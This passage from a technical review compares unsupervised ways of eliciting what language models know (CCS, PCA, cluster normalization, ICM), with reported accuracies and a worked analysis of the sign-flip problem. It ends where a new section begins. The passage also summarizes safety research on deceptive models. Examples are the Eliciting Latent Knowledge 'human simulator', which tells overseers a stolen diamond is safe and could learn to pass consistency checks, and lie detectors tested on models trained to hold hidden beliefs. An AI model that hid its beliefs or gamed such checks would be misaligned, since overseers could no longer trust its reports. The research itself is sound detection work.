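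Random directions do much better than random guesses. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* reports 63.9% accuracy for random directions, compared with 71.1% for CCS. This is probably because truth accounts for much of the difference between the halves of a contrast pair, so most directions overlap with it a little. About half of these overlaps have the wrong sign, which puts accuracy below 50%, but using labels to choose the sign raises it above 50%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* therefore recommends random probes as the baseline and calls a 50% baseline misleading.

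The choice of sign also affects what transfer experiments can establish. Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across tasks, which they took as evidence that models represent truth similarly on different tasks. But they describe choosing the sign separately for each test set, so a probe that gave true statements high scores on one task and low scores on another would count as a success on both. Testing whether the sign can be set on an easy task and used on a hard one requires keeping it fixed between the two.

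### Original and later results

In the original experiments, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. Calibrated zero-shot prompting averaged 67.2%. It asks the model the question without examples and adjusts the threshold so that half of the answers fall on each side. A probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. The comparison between CCS and prompting was not quite even, because CCS needed gold labels to choose its sign. Prompting did not need them, because it uses "Yes" and "No" with the meanings the model learned in pretraining.

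Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd questions and answers before each prompt, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, prompting accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the model, so the fall may have come from the unusual format rather than the false content. This weakens the apparent evidence that activations can stay informative when outputs do not.

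Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method, performs about as well as CCS. It finds the direction along which data vary most, and here the data were the differences between the two halves of each pair. In the original paper, PCA came close to CCS with 70.1% accuracy. In the later *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, PCA did slightly better than CCS, with 73.1%, and a probe trained on gold labels reached 86.7%. Random directions in that comparison achieved about two-thirds of CCS's improvement over 50%.

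Wen and colleagues found larger gaps between CCS and ICM, even though they gave CCS its best layer and sign.

| Task | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Comparing chatbot responses (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

CCS can still be very accurate on suitable data. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments with Llama-2-7b, a small open language model, it scored 99% or more on statements about cities, Spanish translations and comparisons, but only 54% on RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another. They attribute the difference to the contrast pairs, because on the difficult datasets the two halves of a pair did not differ in one clearly separable property. A probe may also find a property other than truth. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports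 that many probes at right angles to one another reach low loss and high accuracy, and each has an undetermined sign.

### Polarity-aware probing

Using more pairs of opposites might help settle the sign. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) pairs each safe statement with a harmful one that opposes it, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". It adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement, producing four texts. A consistent model should agree with one statement about as strongly as it rejects the other.

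They measure this with two numbers. Write s(Yes) and s(No) for the scores of the safe statement with each ending, and h(Yes) and h(No) for those of the harmful one. The contradiction index is

s(Yes) × h(Yes) + s(No) × h(No),

which is high when the model accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency is the average of (s(Yes) − h(No))² and (s(No) − h(Yes))², so it is near zero when agreeing with one statement matches rejecting the other. It becomes negative if the "Yes" and "No" endings disagree about which statement the model favors.

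| Pattern | s(Yes) | s(No) | h(Yes) | h(No) | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Agrees with the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| The first pattern with its sign reversed | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

The first two rows are Sadiekh and colleagues' illustrations of a "safe-aligned" and a "harm-aligned" model, and both score well. The third row is the first with its "Yes" and "No" scores swapped. Both measures stay the same because the swap only reorders the terms in each formula. The test for self-dual functions also predicts this result, because all these relations are negations.

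Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models. To check that the results depended on meaning, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, so the probes were responding to the negation. Models trained to follow instructions had more stable scores than models with only pretraining. These findings help show whether a model separates opposite statements. But a probe without a known sign gives the same results whether the model represents the safe statements or the harmful ones as true. To claim that a model secretly believes the harmful statements, one needs some other reason for choosing the sign.

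### Joining statements with "and"

In an appendix to their paper, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to choose the sign without labels. CCS sorts statements into two clusters but does not determine which contains the true ones. Their method joins one statement from each cluster with "and". If the clusters separate true statements from false ones, exactly one of the two statements is true, so the joined statement is false, and the cluster where the probe places it must be the false one. Joining the same two statements with "or" produces a true statement, which identifies the true cluster.

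Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in cluster A, and both "22 + 59 = 237" and "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" in cluster B. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" gives a false statement, so cluster B is the false one. Reversing the sign of the probe's weights would reverse all the scores, but the joined statement would still be in the same cluster as the sum, so the conclusion would be the same. As a check, "Cats are mammals or 22 + 59 = 237" should be in cluster A.

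*CCS on compound sentences* proposes, for future work, building the meaning of "and" into training by adding the term (p(A and B) − p(A) × p(B))² to the loss. With scores of 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.1 for "A and B", this term is (0.1 − 0.09)², or 0.0001. With every score flipped, it is (0.9 − 0.09)², or about 0.66. The term's stated purpose is to exclude irrelevant directions, but it would also keep a probe and its reversal from having the same loss. It treats A and B as independent, which is only an approximation for related statements.

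Both versions need the model to represent whether each simple statement is true, work out whether the joined statement is true, and represent that result along the same direction. If the score depended mostly on the last part of the sentence, "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" would fall in the same cluster as "22 + 59 = 237", while the same sentence in reverse order would fall in the same cluster as "Cats are mammals". Using both orders would expose this contradiction. A more serious failure would occur if sentences with "and" behaved along the direction as if they contained "or", because the rule would then consistently choose the wrong sign.

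Occasional errors matter less, because the rule is used only once per probe, to pick out the false cluster. If each joined statement had a 60% chance of landing in the correct cluster, and the errors were independent, a majority of 100 statements would identify the false cluster about 97% of the time. But if the chance were 40%, adding statements would make the wrong choice more likely.

### Do truth probes work on compound statements?

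*CCS on compound sentences* trained probes on simple TruthfulQA answers and tested them on pairs of answers joined with "and" or "or". Half the statements of each type were correct. The table gives average accuracies for two large open models.

| Test statements | CCS, Llama 2 70B | Random probe, Llama 2 70B | CCS, Llama 3 70B | Random probe, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75.9% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
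| With "and" | 74.8% | 58.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| With "or" | 63.8% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% |

CCS carried over to statements joined by "and" with almost no loss of accuracy, but did little better than random probes on statements joined by "or". One suggested reason is that "or" can include or exclude the case where both parts are true. Probes trained with gold labels on each type of statement reached about 97% accuracy, so the activations did contain information about whether the compound statements were true, but the CCS probes used only part of it.

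In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B with probes trained on gold labels. Probes trained on simple factual statements ranked both "and" and "or" compounds better than chance, and did notably better with "and" on three topics. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard for most purposes but close to what a rule for choosing the sign requires.

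Bao and colleagues' results for negation are less reassuring. They trained probes on affirmative statements, such as those about animal classes, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six only for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. These probes had learned their sign from gold labels, so even a correct sign for one kind of sentence may not hold for another. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier blamed such failures on the probing methods. Bao and colleagues argue that the weaker language models are mainly responsible, since simple probes succeeded on the strongest one.

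Joining two statements also puts each of them in a new context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth probes respond to preceding text, even irrelevant sentences or strings of random characters. The first part of a joined statement could therefore shift the probe's score for reasons unrelated to "and". *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* reports that models also have trouble with compounds in their written answers, often choosing wrongly among options built with "and", "or" or "neither/nor" even when they judge the separate parts correctly.

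In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang applied the idea directly, using conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The other experiments measure how accurately probes label compounds, not how often the rule finds the right sign. A probe could label 75% of conjunctions correctly even if the rule chose the wrong sign every time. Suppose half the conjunctions have two true parts, a quarter have two false parts, and a quarter have one of each. A probe that labeled the first two groups perfectly and the third entirely wrong would score 75%, but the rule uses only the third group. A test of the remedy should therefore report results for these mixed conjunctions separately, and count how often they lead to the right sign across datasets, models and training runs.

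## When consistent labels follow a different property

Knowing the sign of a probe helps only if the probe separates true statements from false ones. Every contrast pair has one true half and one false half, but many other properties also apply to exactly one half. In this table, 1 means the property applies, and Alice is an imaginary person with some mistaken beliefs.

| Statement | It is true | Most people believe it | Alice believes it |
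|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cats are not mammals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The color red makes bulls angry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The color red does not make bulls angry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven is a prime number | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seven is not a prime number | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every column, the two halves of each pair have opposite values, so all three columns have a CCS loss of zero when used as probe scores. Reversing the sign of the second or third column doesn't turn it into the first.

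### Why the CCS loss allows any property

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same is true of any yes/no property of the questions, however arbitrary. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it does not. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text the score h(q) and the "No" text the score 1 − h(q). The scores add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The probe answers "Yes" to exactly the questions that have the property.

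The proof requires only that h take the values 0 and 1, so the property could be "the question has an even number of letters". N questions have 2^N possible sets of 0/1 answers, and all of them have the lowest possible loss.

A second theorem covers scores between 0 and 1, the only kind a real probe produces. Given any trained probe and any chosen set of answers, we can replace both of the probe's scores p by 1 − p wherever it disagrees with the chosen answer. The new probe gives all the chosen answers, and the symmetric version of the loss never changes. The flip makes this replacement for every question, but the theorem holds for any selection of questions.

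Both proofs assume that a probe can be any function of the text, which is not true of a linear probe.

### What a linear probe can express

One valid defense of CCS is that a linear probe cannot sort new questions by whether they have an even number of letters unless some direction in the activations corresponds to that property.

The limit gives less protection on a small training set. If the activations for each text contain more numbers than there are texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labeling that uses both labels. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 4,096 numbers per text, so this condition holds for training sets of up to about 2,000 contrast pairs. Most of these labelings would fail on new questions. The main concern is properties other than truth that the model represents, because a probe that follows one of them keeps doing so on new questions.

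More flexible probes can go wrong in more ways. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied CCS to simple facts and their negations, using LLaMA 30b (33 billion parameters). The loss was low, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. One probe, a small neural network, had a loss of 0.003, compared with 0.25 for a probe that scores every text 0.5. The network's average score was 0.99 for affirmative sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". A linear probe could hardly have done the same, because centering the activations gives both groups the same average weighted sum.

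An inserted word such as "Banana" might seem harmless to a linear probe, since it appears in both halves of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it can still make the halves differ. Language models sometimes represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two features is present. Suppose one number in the activations depends on the inserted word and the answer together:

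| Inserted word | Text with "positive" | Text with "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | 1 |

If the two words are equally common, each column averages zero, so centering changes nothing. A probe that uses this number gives the two halves of every pair opposite scores and outputs "positive" whenever the word is "Banana".

Laurito and colleagues also connect the CCS loss to salience, which they define as how much the activations vary along a direction. Write x and y for the centered values of a pair's two halves along some direction. The variance of their difference is

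average of x² + average of y² − 2 × average of xy.

The first two terms are large if the values are far from zero, which allows confident scores. The last term adds to the total if x and y have opposite signs, which makes the scores consistent. A direction that strongly separates the two halves therefore tends to have a low CCS loss.

Larger weights can make up for a weaker separation. Values of 0.1 and −0.1 produce the same scores as 3 and −3 if the weights are thirty times as large. But training starts with small weights and runs for a limited time, so it favors directions where the values already differ a lot. CCS can succeed if truth is one of these directions, and its accuracy on many standard datasets suggests it often is.

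### Experiments with words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each setting. They also tried PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method.

The inserted words "Banana" and "Shed" misled the Chinchilla probes on film reviews, but on a task about the topic of a text, the correct answer stood out more than the inserted word. PCA and k-means still did well on that task, while CCS found the correct answer from some starting points and the inserted word from others. The words also had less effect on the instruction-trained model.

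A more realistic version of the experiment added a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. With Chinchilla and T5-11B, a single mention made the label-free probes predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This took several repetitions with the instruction-trained model. Probes trained on gold labels could still predict the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

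These probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the last word of the prompt, "positive" or "negative", matches the word used for her opinion.

In another experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. Its examples showed her identifying topics correctly, except that she refused to call anything a company because she disliked capitalism. The researchers set the sign of each probe using only texts on other topics. On Chinchilla, the CCS probes did well on those topics, but almost half gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. A trusted answer about an album or a building would have confirmed the sign of such a probe without revealing the problem.

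This result may be uncommon. PCA and k-means were mostly correct about companies, as was CCS on the instruction-trained model. Laurito and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with three other models and found high accuracy in all of them.

### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalization. It averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and then centers the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group.

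In the "Banana" example, one group would contain the pairs with "Banana". All its "positive" texts have the value 1 and all its "negative" texts have −1, so centering turns both into 0 and removes the distraction. Information about truth remains if the group contains both positive and negative reviews. Averaging the two halves of each pair before grouping should prevent the pairs from being grouped by truth, because one half is true and the other false.

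The table shows the results for film reviews on Mistral-7B, another small open model.

| Distraction | Probe | Standard centering | Cluster normalization | Probe trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. But like standard centering, it depends on an even mix of answers, in this case within each group.

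Cluster normalization also does not separate what a model knows from what it attributes to someone else. When a prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, CCS accuracy on a set of tricky factual claims rose from 66% to 76%. With cluster normalization, accuracy rose from 65% to 76%, so the probe still depended on who was supposed to be answering. Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalization on mathematics problems that mentioned a professor's answer, and found no appreciable improvement for CCS or PCA.

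### Why more consistency checks may not isolate truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the difficulty goes beyond any particular probe. Let x be a statement and P any property of it, such as being commonly believed. The laws of probability guarantee that

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as coherent as a probe for "true". They conclude that even checking all the laws of probability would rule out only some of the alternatives.

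This example is less of a problem for CCS than the equation suggests, because CCS applies one probe to both halves of a pair. The statement that red does not make bulls angry is true but not commonly believed, and its opposite is commonly believed but false. Neither statement is both true and commonly believed, so the probe would score both halves 0, and the consistency loss would be 1. "Most people believe it", also among Levinstein and Herrmann's examples, passes this check.

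Checks on compound statements could also exclude a probe that follows common belief. Suppose Ann believes only A, Ben believes only B, and Carol believes both. Most of them believe A and most believe B, but only Carol believes "A and B", so the majority opinion is inconsistent. But one person's beliefs can be fully consistent and still wrong, so no check of logic or probability can exclude a probe that follows them.

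Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs, because knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people think makes it easier to predict text from the internet. They consider it unlikely that there are few enough truth-like features to list and examine one by one, as Burns had suggested there might be.

An earlier version of the problem concerns the beliefs of an AI's human supervisors. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using correct labels from situations that people can fully understand.

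Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports the prediction model's information about the room, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator says that the diamond is safe. The human simulator still gives opposite answers to "Is the diamond there?" and "Is the diamond gone?", as consistency requires.

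Christiano and colleagues considered comparing a reporter's answers across similar situations. Suppose someone tampers with the camera in two nearly identical thefts, but a viewer can see the tampering in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that case, and the inconsistency might expose it. But a dishonest reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They call their argument far from watertight, since fooling the checks might take much more computation than answering honestly.

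More recent experiments have not settled whether activations can reveal hidden beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that contradicted their answers. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models induced to lie by a prompt. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though this was partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

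### Tests on more natural data

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on three difficulties that they expect in real use.

| Difficulty | Data | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Another property is more salient than the requested one | Mathematics solutions, political statements, comments on news sites | Label by the requested property |
| The training set is unbalanced | Mathematics solutions, computer commands | Rank correct or safe examples higher |
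| Some questions have no definite answer | Mathematics solutions mixed with political value judgments | Be confident only about the mathematics |

Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B, but those on questions without definite answers used the 70B version, and those on computer commands used both. The methods tested included CCS, PCA, random probes, prompting methods and easy-to-hard training. One of the prompting methods, bootstrapped prompting, puts examples labeled by the model into the prompt, has the model label the data again with that prompt, and repeats the process. Easy-to-hard training trains a probe on gold labels for an easy task, here judging which of two numbers is larger, and then applies it to a harder one.

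#### More salient properties

For each mathematics problem, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers added one of three cues to favor or mark a randomly chosen solution.

| Added cue | Usual change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| "a professor said the answer is", followed by a number | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra or altered punctuation | Within 5 points |
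| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient cue. But they inferred its salience from that reduction, so the experiment does not test this explanation separately. Some of the reduction may also come from reasonable trust in a professor, since nothing in the prompt indicates that the opinion is random.

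The political statements came from LIAR, a dataset based on the fact-checking website PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the labels from every method matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When it asked about factual correctness, only ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that matched correctness better. Even the labels from the probe trained on gold labels for number comparisons still matched political leaning better.

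The methods labeled news comments for either toxicity or sexually explicit content, depending on the prompt. When the prompt was about sexual content, every label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual content, or better. The method that succeeded on political statements was among those that failed here. Without gold labels, a developer could not have known which method to trust on which task.

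#### Unbalanced data

The computer commands came in sequences of ten, and some sequences downloaded and ran malware. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, every method had an AUROC of 0.75 or less, except easy-to-hard training on the 70B model, which reached 0.87. That method never used the unbalanced data, and it was unreliable, reaching only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set.

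*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the same experiments, attributes the weak results on balanced data to salient features such as answer length. Balancing the data would therefore not be enough to fix the method.

#### Questions without a definite answer

To test whether a method was suitably uncertain about value judgments, Canavan and colleagues mixed equal shares of mathematics and political scores and calculated

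relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores.

If the mathematics scores are 1 and −1 equally often and every political score is 0, the variances are 1 and 0.5, and relative confidence is 100%. If the political scores are also 1 and −1 equally often, relative confidence falls to 50%.

No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS largely separated mathematics from politics instead of correct answers from incorrect ones. Bootstrapped prompting treated the value judgments as facts and labeled all the politically liberal ones correct. The researchers acknowledge that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic and may have made it easier for methods to sort examples by their source.

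### Ensembles and labeled easy tasks

If truth is not the most salient property, it might be one of the next most salient. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, either random or PCA components, and tried two ways of weighting them.

Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half the examples. This keeps probes with opposite signs from canceling out. But the method also relies on agreement, so if most probes follow political leaning, the combined score probably will too.

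The other approach gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy task, which has gold labels. The formula gives a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task about twenty times the weight of one with 0.6. Single probes were also trained on a combination of the CCS loss for the hard task and an ordinary loss for the labeled easy task.

These methods sometimes helped, as the PCA ensembles did on political statements, but none worked reliably across the three difficulties. The experiments did not test fine-tuning or consistency checks more elaborate than those of CCS, so it is unclear whether these would do better.

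Labels on an easy task can rule out a property that doesn't predict the correct answers. Political leaning, for instance, doesn't predict which of two numbers is larger. But "an educated person would agree" predicts it almost perfectly, so these labels cannot distinguish that property from truth. Distinguishing them requires questions that educated people get wrong but for which someone has a trustworthy answer.

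## Labeling data by mutual predictability

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) has an advantage over probes because its labels are words, and a pretrained model already associates "true" and "false" with different kinds of statements. Wen and colleagues use these associations to label a whole dataset without an answer key. Training on the resulting labels often works about as well as training on gold labels, but the score itself may do little to prevent "true" and "false" from being swapped.

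### The score

ICM presents each item as a claim followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and the label is the next word, "True" or "False". To measure how predictable a label is, it fills a prompt with all the other items and their labels, adds the item in question, and takes the probability that the pretrained model gives to its label. It repeats this for every item and adds up the logarithms:

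P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other items and their labels)

Here D is the labeled dataset, xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. The highest possible value is 0, which requires the model to assign probability 1 to every label given the others.

The full score subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts each contradictory pair of labels twice, once in each order. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

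The four statements about lying and hacking unit tests show how the two terms interact. The probabilities in this table are invented, and within each labeling, all four labels have the same probability.

| Labeling | Probability of each label | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Flipped | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| Alphabetical | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
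| All "true" | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

In the correct labeling, "Honesty is more harmless than lying" and "Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" are both labeled true. Wen and colleagues argue that these two labels predict each other because both follow from the model's concept of harmlessness. The flipped labels are less probable because they contradict what the model learned in pretraining. The alphabetical labels don't follow a concept the model is likely to recognize from four examples.

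The last row has the best score, even though it contains two contradictory pairs. With α at 50, raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 is enough to offset the penalty for one contradictory pair. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

### The search

A dataset of 2,560 items has 2^2560 possible labelings, so ICM can't try them all. It uses a version of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

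1. ICM gives random labels to a few items, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another item, which may be new or already labeled. It favors new items that could contradict an existing label.
3. It puts the other labeled items into the prompt and gives the chosen item the label that the model finds more probable.
4. If this label contradicts another one, ICM tries every consistent combination of labels for the two items and selects the one with the highest score.
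5. It compares the new score with the old one and keeps the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T). The number T, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Each new item adds a negative logarithm to the sum, so the score rises only if the new label makes the existing ones easier to predict. If a new label has a probability of 0.9 and does not affect the others, the score falls by 5.3. ICM would have a 59% chance of accepting that label at the first step but only a 1.6% chance at the thousandth, when T is about 1.3.

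ICM tries to fix contradictions between labels before comparing the result with what it had. A correct label can therefore be kept even when it contradicts several wrong ones, because the wrong ones can be changed first.

The number of initial labels also matters. With none, the model had too little context about the task and did little better than chance. When Wen and colleagues started from a complete set of labels, either random or produced by the model without examples, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

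### Results

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on the finished labels, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table compares the results with those from other sources of labels, including OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o.

| Task | ICM labels | Gold labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
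| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |

Without examples or training, the Llama models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, 48% on GSM8K and 50% on Alpaca. The human labels for Alpaca came from one annotator per item, while the test answers were the majority view of four annotators. ICM's lead on Alpaca means that its labels produced slightly better agreement with that majority than labels from single annotators did.

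The TruthfulQA result may be too high. In a January 2026 blog post, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain that the consistency check for this dataset uses information from the gold labels. It requires two answers to a question to have the same label exactly when their gold labels match. If the model recognizes one answer as obviously false, the check can then supply the correct labels for other answers to the same question that the model is unsure about.

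ICM's remaining errors are not random. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate sets made by adding random errors to gold labels, and ICM's labels always led to better test results. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

#### A chat assistant

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They labeled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and trained a reward model, which scores responses, on the labels. They then used these scores to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with production-quality human labels.

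This required a faster version of ICM, because the original must fit all the labeled examples into one prompt. The faster version first has the pretrained model label everything without examples. It then divides the data into parts and relabels each part using a copy of the model fine-tuned on the others. When labels contradict each other, it keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to match.

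The two assistants had about the same average score. The one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the judge was another reward model from Anthropic, so the scores may not reflect how useful people would find the assistants. The human-labeled reward model was more accurate on average than the ICM one. On two difficult test sets, it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

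In an earlier experiment, described in the Anthropic blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A preference model favored it over an assistant trained with human labels. The researchers note that people still have to describe the task, since the method offers limited control over what the trained model does.

#### Poems about the sun

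Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. The instructions were only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than chance, because a pretrained model does not treat mentioning the sun as a sign of a better poem. Labels that followed the rule would have been perfectly consistent, and easy to predict once there were enough of them, but nothing guided the search toward them.

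#### Removing the contradiction check

The collapse on Alpaca without the contradiction check was an extreme case. Wen and colleagues report that the best result is often about as good without the check, but results vary more between runs. They conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to ICM's success and probably enforces many relations between statements that simple rules would miss.

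### What stops a full flip?

The contradiction check can detect a flip on some tasks, but the rule for comparisons cannot, so Alpaca, the blog posts and the data for the Claude assistant have no protection against one. On TruthfulQA, the check that Shrivastava and colleagues describe cannot detect a flip either, because it determines only which answers must share a label. On these tasks, distinguishing the correct labels from the flipped ones depends on mutual predictability.

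An idealized calculation shows how much it can contribute. Suppose a predictor can label a dataset by a familiar concept, such as harmlessness, or by its negation. Before any labels are given, it assigns the concept a probability of 0.95 and the negation 0.05. It assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong and uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities from the labels. Real language models follow this rule only roughly, so the calculation illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate any model's behavior.

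In the natural labeling, all N labels follow the concept, and in the flipped labeling, they all follow its negation. The joint probabilities of the two labelings are

natural: 0.95 × 0.9^N + 0.05 × 0.1^N

flipped: 0.05 × 0.9^N + 0.95 × 0.1^N

With three or more labels, the terms containing 0.1^N hardly matter, so the natural labeling is about 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable, however many labels there are. This is an advantage of about 4.2 bits, where each bit is a factor of two.

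The joint probability is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to each label after seeing the earlier ones:

| Label | Probability in the natural labeling | Probability in the flipped labeling |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Eleventh | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Only the first few labels provide evidence against the flip, because after several flipped labels the predictor assigns more probability to further flips.

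ICM, however, predicts each label from all the others. With three labels, each prediction uses the other two, so all three have the probabilities in the third row. The natural labeling gains log₂(0.899/0.748), or 0.27 bits, on each label, for a total of 0.8 bits. With eleven labels, each prediction uses ten others, and the advantage almost disappears.

| Number of labels | Advantage in joint probability | Advantage in the sum of leave-one-out predictions |
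|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 2 | 3.9 bits | 2.7 bits |
| 3 | 4.2 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 5 | 4.2 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 11 | 4.2 bits | less than a millionth of a bit |

For this predictor, a complete set of flipped labels would score practically the same as the correct set. The search could favor the natural labels only early on, while the prompt contains few labels. Even that would be unreliable with eight random labels. Each flipped label multiplies the odds in favor of the negation by nine, so two more flipped labels than natural ones outweigh the initial odds of 19 to 1 against it. At least five of eight random labels are wrong 36% of the time, and the predictor would then usually continue to predict flipped labels.

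Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that real models are less easily shifted from the labels' usual meanings than the idealized predictor is. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA, random initial labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. For the idealized predictor, eight wrong labels would have favored the flip by odds of about two million to one.

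Wen and colleagues explain that the search can gradually correct a few bad labels. But only the small initial set was wrong in this experiment, so it does not show whether ICM could recover if every example started with a flipped label. ICM's difficulty when every example starts with a random label suggests that it might not.

### Do real models follow flipped labels?

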